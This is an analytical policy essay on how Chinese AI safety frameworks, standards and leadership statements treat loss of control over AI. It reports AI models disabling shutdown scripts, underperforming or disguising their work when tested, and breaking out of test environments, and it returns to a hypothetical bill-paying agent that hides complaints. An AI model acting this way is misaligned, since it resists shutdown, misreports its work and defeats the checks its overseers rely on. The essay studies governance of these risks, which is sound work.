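Under the principle of coordinating development and security, neither growth nor the prevention of danger may wait for the other. Officials therefore usually respond to a recognized danger by monitoring AI, issuing warnings and preparing for emergencies while companies continue to build it. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the English text of the Shanghai speech, Xi (2026) compares AI to a fine steed that should gallop "with both speed and stability". A January 2026 report on AI safety governance by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government think tank, calls for a "safety core" inside the "development flywheel".

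The 2024 framework calls for developers and service providers to report flaws and incidents, for the authorities to share the information, and for everyone to have an emergency plan and practice it. Higher-ranking texts followed. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) found references to AI safety in government plans for public safety and emergencies early that year, and *AI Safety in China #23* reports a new clause on AI in the revised Cybersecurity Law and a standard for responding to AI emergencies.

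This arrangement is sensible for many dangers. If a new model helps fraudsters, victims complain, the company fixes or withdraws it, and the next version is better. Stopping all development to prevent that would give up a lot for little benefit.

It works less well when the failure looks like success, as with the bill-paying agent's low count of complaints. Emergency plans also depend on having time to carry them out, and there may not be enough if a system has copied itself to other computers before anyone raises the alarm.

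Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* summarizes a November 2025 report in which CAICT ranks AI risks by the severity of the harm, its likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT gives medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in some industries, because they are likely but do limited damage. It gives "medium-low" priority to self-awareness and loss of control in highly capable AI. It considers the potential harm very severe but unlikely in the near term, and calls for long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

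The ranking is open to objection even if CAICT is right about the likelihood. If a data leak is certain and a loss of control has a one-in-a-thousand chance but would do a million times as much damage, the expected damage from loss of control is still a thousand times greater. CAICT would need a reason to give severity less weight than this, such as doubt about whether anyone can estimate such small chances. Immature technology is also a questionable reason for low priority, because the technology has matured a good deal since November 2025, and safety research takes years and is most useful if it starts before the technology matures.

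Some Chinese experts want the state to be able to suspend risky AI work as well as monitor and prepare for risks. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposes a "safety valve" that would let the State Council, under strict conditions, suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies. An expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which China's internet regulator organizes, proposed international emergency procedures that include suspending risky experiments. Officials could accept either proposal without giving up the principle, since halting one dangerous project would not halt development as a whole. Still, Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China weighed development more heavily than risk in both rhetoric and practice, so anyone seeking a suspension will probably have to justify it.

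### The first safety framework

TC260's 2024 framework sorts AI risks into two classes of 13 each. Inherent risks come from models, data and computing systems, and include biased training data, unexplained outputs and stolen algorithms. Application risks arise when people use AI, and the framework divides them into cyberspace, real-world, cognitive and ethical risks. The last of the 26, listed under ethical risks, is that AI may become uncontrollable "in the future". It might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and attempt "to seize control from humans".

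This is a stronger statement than anything in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the framework was meant to implement. The countermeasure is much weaker. A table at the end of the framework matches every risk with a technical response, and the only response listed for this one is that AI systems in key sectors should have efficient emergency controls. The table lists the same response for the risk that AI will change people's views on employment, fertility and education.

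The classification may be part of the problem. A tendency to seek power would presumably form while developers train a model, but the framework lists it under the use of AI, far from the advice on training. Some of that advice would help. It recommends that developers use reliable "alignment algorithms" to keep value and ethical risks controllable, and that commercial products be able to go back to an earlier version. Elsewhere the framework recommends research into how AI reaches decisions and how to correct its errors, to prevent harm from "unintended decisions made by AI systems". An engineer could combine these recommendations and start looking for misaligned agents, but the table would not lead the engineer to do so.

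### What changed in version 2.0

TC260 and CNCERT released the second version on September 15, 2025, under the guidance of the internet regulator. Contributors included Alibaba and Huawei. Like the first version, it is not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expect parts of it to become technical standards fairly quickly, as happened with the labeling of AI-generated content.

| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) |
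|---|---|---|
| Classes of risk | Inherent, application | Inherent, application, secondary |
| Where AI escaping control belongs | Application risks, under ethics | Secondary risks |
| How it might happen | AI gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power | The same, after a sudden leap in intelligence |
| Main countermeasures | Emergency controls in key sectors | Final decisions by humans, circuit breakers, "one-click control", regular tests |
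| Grading | Calls for grades but does not define them | Five levels of risk |

The new class covers wider effects on society. Its official English name is "derivative" risks, but Xi's translators render the same Chinese word, *yansheng*, as "secondary". Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* attributes all three classes to the first version, but TC260's text of that version has only two.

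*Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), a report in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes much of the new class of risks, which includes job losses, pressure on electricity and water supplies, and emotional dependence on chatbots, as well as AI that competes with humanity for control. According to the passage on jobs, which uses Marx's terms, AI is bringing about major adjustments in "the forces and relations of production", and the value of labor weakens as capital, technology and data become more important. Wang Shuixing, who holds that only labor creates value, could accept the claim about labor only if "value" here means something like bargaining power.

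*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University, prints the key passages in Chinese and English, with small but relevant differences. The English says that AI "may" undergo sudden leaps in intelligence, while the Chinese says more cautiously that this "cannot be ruled out" (*bu paichu*), a wording Jiang's translation keeps. The Chinese heading also puts "self-awareness" in quotation marks, perhaps because the drafters were not quite sure of the word.

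The Chinese and English texts also differ in how they state a new principle, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control". The Chinese calls for strictly preventing *shikong fengxian*, risks of losing control, that threaten human survival and development. The official English has "uncontrolled risks", which could mean any danger that people have neglected, so it is less clear and less alarming than the Chinese.

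Yet the same document also uses *shikong* to warn of "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, meaning that terrorists might learn from a chatbot how to make them. In that case the AI does what its user asks. A passage on building international consensus about loss of control likewise begins with limits on who may use AI and for what, to prevent misuse. Only its last sentence, which asks developers to test regularly whether a model could bring a "potential risk of loss of control", is plainly about the model. Counting uses of *shikong* would therefore overestimate how much of the framework is about misaligned agents.

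The countermeasures are an improvement. An appendix of principles for trustworthy AI begins with human control, under which people should keep the final decision at critical stages. For "extreme situations", the framework recommends circuit breakers, which would cut a system off, and "one-click control". Such a switch would stop the bill-paying agent only if someone realized it was needed. Regular testing is more promising because it might reveal the hidden folder before anyone needs the switch.

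Both versions describe AI escaping control as including self-awareness, and a company that took this literally might wait for signs of consciousness. The other elements are easier to test, because researchers can give a model the opportunity to copy itself or obtain more computing power and see what it does.

The five levels run from low to extremely serious risk. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the levels depend on where a system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it spreads. Judging intelligence as well as use partly fills the gap that the Initiative left, and could bring closer scrutiny to an agent that does routine tasks such as paying bills.

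Chinese specialists saw the new version as a change of direction. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory wrote on the regulator's website that the main aim had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the framework had brought existential risks into policy, such as people using AI to develop weapons of mass destruction and AI evolving uncontrollable behavior. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* lists a version 3.0 from TC260 in September 2026. It also reported that month that China's AI regulator had flagged the risk of loss of control.

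### Xi's statements from April 2025 to July 2026

A standards committee can write about AI seizing power without committing the leadership to anything. Xi's statements carry more authority, and his language changed more slowly.

At the April 2025 Politburo session, Xi called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response, and said AI should be safe, reliable and controllable. Xinhua's summary does not mention loss of control. Zheng Nanning, who lectured at the session, warned of loss of control at the World AI Conference a few months later. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, Zheng was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Zheng may have given the Politburo the same warning in April, but no public record shows it.

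In January 2026 Xi warned the Politburo about loss of control. Arcesati notes that he was speaking about future technologies in general, so the remark is weak evidence of a specific concern about AI.

On July 8, 2026, Xi Jinping told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026) describes this as a shift in tone from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". That seems right, but it also limits the phrase to harms that were already apparent, such as fraud, cyberattacks and lost jobs. A catastrophic loss of control over AI had not happened, so it was not an obvious example.

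Xi's speech of July 17 went further. In the second of its four points, he called for AI that is "secure and controllable" and said that AI "should be a trusted tool for humanity". He asked for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "prevent abuses and malicious use, and ensure that AI is always under human control". At the end of the same paragraph, he objected to countries stretching the idea of national security too far in AI, a familiar Chinese complaint about American export controls.

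Xi mentioned loss of control only near the end, when he said that AI was advancing at a staggering speed and that governments must make oversight effective and "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He did not say who might lose control of what. The most natural reading, especially after the earlier demand for human control, is that people might lose control of AI systems. But the sentence is about governing AI's development, so it could also mean that the technology as a whole might advance too fast for governments to manage.

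Xi's use of the word "tool" also leaves open whether he thinks AI can be more than one. He said that AI *should* be a trusted tool, which is a demand, like the one in the *Qiushi* essay. He also asked how people can get along with "thinking machines". In the Chinese text, printed in *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance*, he asks what people should do "when machines begin to think". Yuan Wei, who denies that AI has any purposes of its own, is unlikely to have put it that way. A rhetorical question is weak evidence of what Xi believes about machine minds, but a leader who wanted to insist that AI can never be more than a tool would probably have avoided it.

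*President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a summary published the same day by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, keeps "always under human control" but leaves out "trusted tool" and "loss of control". Any summary leaves things out, but officials tend to preserve the formulas they regard as settled. The summary therefore suggests that in July 2026 they regarded human control as a settled formula, but not yet loss of control.

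### What Lu, Schaefer and Arcesati infer

Xiaomeng Lu, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, focuses mainly on where Xi placed safety in the speech. In earlier speeches, Chinese leaders tended to put it last or mention it briefly among other topics. This time Xi gave prominence to inherent and secondary risks and to early warning. Lu calls the change "subtle but meaningful" and links it to the progress of Chinese models, but leaves open whether it is strategic or opportunistic and whether action will follow.

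Kendra Schaefer, of the consultancy Trivium China, predicts more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish. She also notes that Xi reaffirmed China's support for open-source AI, which becomes riskier as the models get more powerful. Her forecast fits the principle of coordinating development and security, because companies would keep releasing models and the state would check them more carefully. Such checks could catch a misaligned agent, but officials might want them only to keep hackers or terrorists from getting useful tools.

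Arcesati is more doubtful. She thinks it is not yet clear that China's leaders worry about alignment as the international AI safety community understands it. The word "inherent" is one sign that they might, since it could refer to flaws in the design of models. But the *Qiushi* essay suggests to her that the Party has a broader idea of human control, which includes preserving people's own judgment and power. She also leaves open whether possible restrictions on foreign access to Chinese models would reflect a fear of misalignment or of leaking technology. She suggests watching whether technical safety research speeds up or the state merely tightens its control over the industry.

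The safety frameworks give another reason for her doubt. Version 2.0 uses the same pair of terms as Xi's "inherent and secondary". If his phrase follows that version, "inherent" covers risks like bias, made-up answers and stolen algorithms, while a machine competing with humanity for control is a "secondary" risk. It would then be a mistake to read "inherent" as the sign of a concern with loss of control. Both words are compatible with a concern with misalignment, but neither proves it, because each category includes many unrelated risks.

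Arcesati's caution seems justified, though it leaves room for a middle position. Xi could be worried that AI systems will escape human control, and want a way to stop them, without having any view about how that would happen. The engineers who build the systems do need a theory of training errors, so what they are told to test matters more than Xi's choice of words.

### What state media printed about superintelligence

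Chinese newspapers have been more explicit about loss of control than China's leaders. In February 2026, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpted a *People's Daily* commentator's interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng warned that if a superintelligence's goals differ from human values, even small deviations could become catastrophic because its abilities would amplify them.

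This is the alignment problem, much as safety researchers describe it. Zeng also doubts that a leading alignment method, training models partly on people's judgments of their answers, will work for a system whose thoughts people cannot follow. He proposes instead that AI develop empathy and moral intuition by itself, but the excerpts give no way to tell real empathy from a good imitation. He would rather "slow down a bit" than rush into a situation nobody can reverse.

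Zeng also distinguishes superintelligence from human-level AI, which he still calls a tool for processing information. An official could therefore accept everything he says and still treat present systems as tools. China Daily added that the views do not necessarily represent its own. The interview is evidence that the press may print such warnings, but not that the leadership shares them.

In March, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026) quoted the engineer Wu Hequan, who considers AI agents "more than just tools" and warns that they may exceed their authority and act without approval. Wu wants limits on what each agent may do, a complete record of its behavior, and a gradual increase in authority, starting with simple tasks. The record would help the accountant a great deal, because it would show every complaint that the bill-paying agent moved. Gradual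 authorization is less reliable, since an agent with a low complaint count would seem to have earned more trust.

Five days after Xi's speech, the overseas edition of the People's Daily (2026) asked two specialists about his question on thinking machines. Zhu Konglin, a professor of AI in Beijing, gave the familiar answer that AI is neither good nor evil and that the risks come from how people and AI interact. But Li Dehao, who runs a digital industry institute in Guangdong, said that businesses have begun to give AI long-term goals, such as earning money continuously, and that without constraints an AI system may reach such a goal by acting against human interests. In his example, people choose the goal but not the means, much as the agent's developers wanted fewer complaints and never thought of the folder. The newspaper printed both answers on one page without remarking on the difference.

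### Human control in the talks with Trump

Xi used the language of human control in the United States in the autumn of 2026. The Business Times' *Under human control* (2026) reports that he urged AI safeguards at the White House on September 24, while Trump resisted curbs. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the two agreed on a channel for AI safety, and the White House said they would call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Zeng uses "super intelligence" to mean machines that surpass people. If officials adopt it as their name for AI in general, its use in a joint statement will no longer indicate a concern with such machines.

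Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump rejected global AI regulation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. In the Chinese account, Xi asked both countries to deal with AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also reports this request.

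The American account is narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on November 20 that the leaders had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

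China could easily have agreed to this, since its arms control white paper of November 2025 had already called for keeping weapon systems under human control and for "safe, reliable and controllable" military uses of AI. But a rule that a person must approve each strike mainly establishes who is responsible. If developers rewarded a system for seeming accurate, it may leave out the targets it is least sure of, and an officer may approve its list without knowing this. The officer has made the decision, but the system has still pursued an aim nobody intended. Human approval would prevent this only if the officer had the time and means to check the list.

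### Testing the texts against a definition

In December 2025, the Tsinghua glossary that prints the frameworks in two languages also proposed a definition of loss of control for AI. Li Qiang, the military law scholar who wrote it, had found no established definition in Chinese writing. Under this definition, AI is out of control if it fails to operate according to the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

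The "or" makes the definition very broad. A translation program that garbles a menu fails to do what people intended, but in ordinary speech nobody would call that a loss of control. With "and" instead, the definition would roughly describe a misaligned agent that people cannot stop. Even so, Li Qiang's two conditions are useful for sorting the official texts, because a text may address only one of them. The glossary also quotes a 2025 white paper on AI agents that lists a mismatch in an agent's objective as one cause of loss of control.

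Li Qiang borrows a further distinction from international law. A state has "overall control" of an armed group if it funds the group and helps plan its operations, but "effective control" of a particular act only if it ordered that act. By analogy, the company has overall control of its bill-paying agent, which it installed and can direct, but it did not have effective control when the agent hid complaints, because nobody ordered that. Officials who ask for human control of AI rarely say which kind they mean, and a company could truthfully report overall control while lacking effective control.

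| Text | What it can be shown to mean by loss of control |
|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | Attackers or careless users disrupting a system; a future AI seizing power from people |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | The same future AI; weapons knowledge reaching terrorists |
| Xi at the Politburo, January 2026 | A danger of future technologies in general |
| Zeng in China Daily, February 2026 | A superintelligence whose goals differ from human values |
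| Xi in Shanghai, July 17, 2026 | Probably AI outside human control, from an unstated cause |
| Li Dehao in the *People's Daily*, July 2026 | AI pursuing an assigned goal by harmful means |
| Chinese account of the Shenzhen talks, November 2026 | AI outside human control, again from an unstated cause |

Both frameworks meet Li Qiang's second condition because they describe an AI system that people could no longer supervise. They also describe one that seeks power nobody gave it. This is misalignment in substance, although the frameworks attribute it to a leap in intelligence or to self-awareness rather than to ordinary mistakes in training. On the most natural reading, Xi's speech also meets the second condition, but it is unclear whether it meets the first. The plainest statements that an AI system might have the wrong goals are ones that Zeng and Li Dehao signed or gave in interviews, and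 officials do not have to repeat them.

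## Whether the doctrine explains China's rules and research priorities

Engineers use technical standards to test Chinese AI models before release, so if the idea that AI is only a tool has influenced what China requires of companies, those standards should show it. They do contain very little about misaligned agents, but there are at least three other plausible reasons for that. Official attention to loss of control also grew between 2024 and 2026, while the Marxist premises stayed the same.

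### What the generative AI standard tests

In February 2024, TC260, the committee behind the safety frameworks, published its requirements for generative AI services, which are the basic test for chatbots. The revised version, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect that November as national standard GB/T 45654-2025. The "T" means the standard is only recommended, but regulators can use it when they register and test services, so companies have good reason to follow it. Both versions sort 31 risks into the same five groups.

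| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Subversion, separatism, pornography, harmful falsehoods | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender, age or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Harm to health, privacy or reputation | 20 |
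| Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

A company must write at least 2,000 test questions and update them every month. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company chooses the topics of most of the rest. It then draws at least 1,000 questions at random, and at least 90 percent of the model's unfiltered answers must be free of all 31 risks.

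Two more question sets, each with at least 500 questions, test when the model refuses to answer. The company draws 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse (285 of 300) and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer (15 of 300). The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a model that avoids politics altogether will fail.

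None of this tests a model for unintended goals. The closest requirement is a regular check for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. That check may catch sabotage, but nobody planted the bill-paying agent's habit of hiding complaints. The agent could give 2,000 acceptable answers and still hide complaints. The standard probably wouldn't apply to it anyway, because it covers only services for the public. The model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code might well fail, since some of its advice was violent, but the testers would learn only that it had given bad answers.

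In the general provisions of the 2024 version, TC260 told companies to "exercise caution" toward AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. But that sentence was in chapter 4, and the safety assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so companies didn't have to show what they had done about it. The 2025 standard leaves out the sentence, which was the only reference to deceptive AI in the document that companies test against. About five months later, version 2.0 of the safety framework gave more space to loss of control.

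### Ethics reviews and rules for agents

The ethics measures of April 2026 cover research as well as finished products. According to Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026), reviewers should focus on human well-being, fairness and justice, and whether the technology is controllable and trustworthy.

Three kinds of project also need a second review by outside experts:

- systems that combine people and machines and strongly affect behavior, emotions or health
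- programs that can mobilize public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk

The experts have 30 days to respond, and the ethics committee should normally check on the project at least every six months afterward. The rule on autonomous systems could cover a misaligned agent, but whether it does depends on where the agent is used as well as how autonomous it is. An agent that adjusts drug doses in a hospital would need the second review, while one that pays suppliers probably would not.

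On May 8, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration, the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued guidelines for AI agents. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* describes the guidelines as the first Chinese document to treat agents systematically as a separate subject. Earlier regulation had focused on registering models, moderating content and protecting data.

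The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that, under Chinese guidelines, developers must get better at detecting, interrupting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The guidelines also list "operational loss of control" as a security risk, alongside poisoned data and software vulnerabilities. A company that took this seriously would keep copies of the suppliers' messages and have a way to restore them, though it would still have to notice that some were missing.

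Much of the other official work on agents in 2026 is about connecting them. Ma Aiping's *《人工智能 智能体互联》系列8项国家标准正式发布*, a report in a science newspaper, describes eight national guidance documents on how agents identify themselves, find each other and use tools. The Cyberspace Administration's July 17 initiative applies the same idea internationally. CADE's *China proposes global cooperation initiative for AI agents* explains that it is a non-binding proposal for common identification methods, interfaces and standards. It also calls for cybersecurity and ethical safeguards when companies design, deploy and run agents. An identity code would help the accountant prove which agent had moved the complaints, but not predict what it was likely to do next.

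The authorities have started to build a safety benchmark, a standard set of tests, for large models. Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026) cites data leaks and hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) among the concerns behind it.

### Four explanations for the neglect

Until 2024, Chinese rules hardly mentioned misaligned agents, and the main standard still has no test for them. Four explanations seem plausible, and each leads to different expectations.

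| Explanation | What one would expect if it is right |
|---|---|
| Doctrine: officials believe that AI is a tool and cannot have goals of its own | The neglect lasts as long as the belief does, and countries without Marxism do not share it |
| Lag: Chinese models were too weak to be dangerous | Attention rises as Chinese models catch up |
| Organization: the regulators' job is to supervise content and applications | Tests examine what the public sees, and a new danger enters the rules together with a new kind of product |
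| Growth: strict rules would slow the industry down | Warnings multiply faster than duties, and other countries that compete in AI behave similarly |

In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Lu, of Eurasia Group, suggests that decision-makers thought it was enough to regulate applications because Chinese models lagged. She writes that at the time they saw the safety of foundation models, the large general models on which companies build products, as a distant concern.

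The organization explanation best accounts for the contents of the standard. Han Kun's overview lists successive rules for particular applications, starting with recommendation algorithms in 2022 and synthetic media in 2023. Both of these require companies to register services that can shape public opinion or mobilize society, and the 2025 standard mainly covers the same kind of service. A regulator with that job would naturally test what a chatbot writes, even if all its staff believed that AI could develop goals of its own.

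Loss of control also entered the detailed rules in the way this explanation suggests. The 2025 standard for chatbots left it out, but it appeared in May 2026 as a risk of agents, which were a new kind of product.

The same guidelines provide some evidence for the growth explanation. Yang (2026), in *China issues guidelines to regulate, promote AI agents*, presents them as part of the "AI Plus" program, and the planning commission, which is mainly responsible for development, was one of the three bodies that issued them.

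### The timing of official warnings

Yuan called AI a tool in 2021, and Wen Ping and Xi were still using the word in July 2026. Over the same period, official attention to loss of control grew. The rules did not mention it at first, the 2024 framework listed it last of 26 risks, and Xi later included it in his speech. The belief that AI is a tool stayed the same throughout, so it cannot by itself explain this change.

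The clearest case is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, published in September 2026. It includes a risk called "behavior deviating from expectations", in which a model trying to finish a task may break rules, acquire permissions and resources without authorization, deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. A box describes cases from industry reports. Some models rewrote or disabled the shutdown script so they could keep working after a user told them to shut down. Others deliberately did worse on a task, or disguised what they had done, once they recognized that they were being tested. Some also broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores.

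The description fits misaligned agents, or something very close to them, and does not depend on self-awareness or a sudden leap in intelligence. TC260's version 2.0 listed AI escaping human control as a secondary risk. Version 3.0 does too, but it also lists the behavior that could lead to escape among the inherent risks of models, treating it as a flaw in the model.

TC260 also uses Marxist vocabulary in the same document, where it calls AI a technological tool for developing the productive forces. This is one of three descriptions of AI, each of which introduces a class of risk. As a product of information technology, AI has defects of its own. As a tool, it can be misused. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it may disrupt society and even escape human control. The doctrine is not a strict barrier to discussing such risks, since the drafters could call AI a tool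 and still write about models that refuse to shut down.

Supporters of the doctrinal explanation could argue that the doctrine changed too, from Yuan's claim that AI cannot rule people to Wen Ping's demand that it should not. But Wen Ping's essay appeared almost two years after the first framework, so in that case the theory followed the policy. The doctrine could also have delayed official attention without preventing it. Timing alone cannot settle this, because nobody knows how soon the same officials would have reacted without the doctrine.

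The lag explanation fits the later dates well. *全球人工智能治理趋势* ("Trends in global AI governance"), by Yao Xu and colleagues (2026), cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the lead of American models over Chinese ones was very large in 2023, much smaller by early 2025, and only 2.7 percent in March 2026. Xi's Shanghai speech came four months later. The Straits Times reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British government test environment, so Chinese regulators now have an example of this from their own industry.

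Lu's explanation fits the country's leaders, who spoke up late, better than the technical committees, which acted earlier. TC260 wrote its sentence about deceptive AI in February 2024 and its first framework that September, when Chinese models were still clearly behind. Discussion abroad is a likelier source of the committee's concern, since China had signed the Bletchley Declaration only four months before the February document. Foreign experiments probably mattered as well. Yao Xu and colleagues at Fudan University report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 percent of test runs. Chinese officials could learn from that result without having a comparable model.

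### Comparison with Europe and the United States

The EU also began by regulating applications. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted systems mainly by their use, with strict duties for AI in areas such as hiring and policing. Lawmakers added separate rules for general-purpose models only after ChatGPT had become popular. They were not following a Marxist theory of tools, so China's similar start can be explained without one.

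The difference came afterward. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI names four dangers that developers of the most advanced models should assess:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce serious risks from such models. In the same year, China's national standard dropped its only sentence about deceptive AI.

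Doctrine might explain that difference, but so might the way each side organizes regulation. The AI Act grew largely out of European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to look for whatever might go wrong. The Chinese standard grew out of online content regulation. European rules also emphasize human authority. The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, much as the Chinese guidelines leave the final decision about an agent's actions to its user.

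Europe is also a problem for the lag explanation, because it has produced few of the world's leading models, yet its code lists loss of control as a risk. Lu's argument still holds if the relevant models are the ones people in a country use, rather than the ones it produces. Europeans use American models, but the leading American companies do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so for years Chinese regulators dealt mostly with weaker domestic models.

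This comparison supports the growth explanation, since governments with very different philosophies have been reluctant to burden an industry they hope will put them ahead of their rivals. Yao Xu and colleagues point out that the second Trump administration revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the summits in Paris and India paid less attention to safety than to innovation and investment. Chinese scholars have an interest in drawing attention to these events, but the events did happen.

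Official warnings in China also go further than companies' legal duties, as the growth explanation predicts. Version 3.0 of the framework describes models that refuse to shut down, but it is guidance, like the earlier versions, and it also calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority" (*diyi yaowu*). The national standard, which has pass-fail thresholds, does not test for any of the behavior in the box. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions whether regulators can enforce the standard's stricter rules when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

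Companies' disclosures are consistent with this. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) summarizes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. The developers had published a safety result specific to the model for 31 of them, and had done so by launch for only nine. They may have run other tests privately, so the study measures disclosure rather than testing. But the government could have required them to publish the results and evidently has not.

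### The search for direct evidence

None of the standards, guidelines and frameworks discussed here shows that someone dropped a test, turned down a grant or rewrote a safety policy on the ground that AI is only a tool. Such a document would be the best evidence for the doctrinal explanation. The 2025 standard does not mention the tool argument. The 41 organizations that drafted it include DeepSeek, Huawei, several universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, but no Party school, and no school of Marxism under its own name. A scholar from a school of Marxism could still have taken part, because the list names universities but not their departments.

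The Party's political doctrine shaped the standard, since "socialist core values" come first and account for at least 400 of the test questions. But this reflects the Party's wish to control political speech, which does not depend on any theory of what a machine can be. An official who feared superintelligence could want the same censorship.

Marxist premises are also compatible with many different policies. *Experimentalist Governance* (2026), an article in the Chinese *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, opens with AI's effects on productivity and the relations of production. It proposes controlled experiments, better sharing of information, protection of rights, and exemptions from liability, all of which a non-Marxist economist could also recommend.

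Whether the doctrine affects research priorities is an open question. Grants for Marxist scholarship show that the state pays for the theory, but not that the theory determines which engineering projects get money. Finding out would require reading the calls for proposals from the science ministry and the National Natural Science Foundation of China. Strong evidence would be a call that funded work on biased algorithms but excluded work on deceptive models on the grounds that machines have no purposes, or a reviewer's report that rejected an alignment project for the same reason. The laboratories' safety documents could also help, but there is little to examine when companies publish results for one model in 28.

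The doctrine could also affect the rules without leaving a written trace. An official who has read many essays about people deferring to algorithms, and none about models that cheat on tests, may never think to ask for a test for cheating. Version 3.0 now makes this less likely, because anyone who revises the national standard can read in it that models have disabled their own shutdown scripts. If the next revision still contains no test for such behavior, the wish for growth or the regulators' focus on content will be a better explanation than ignorance.
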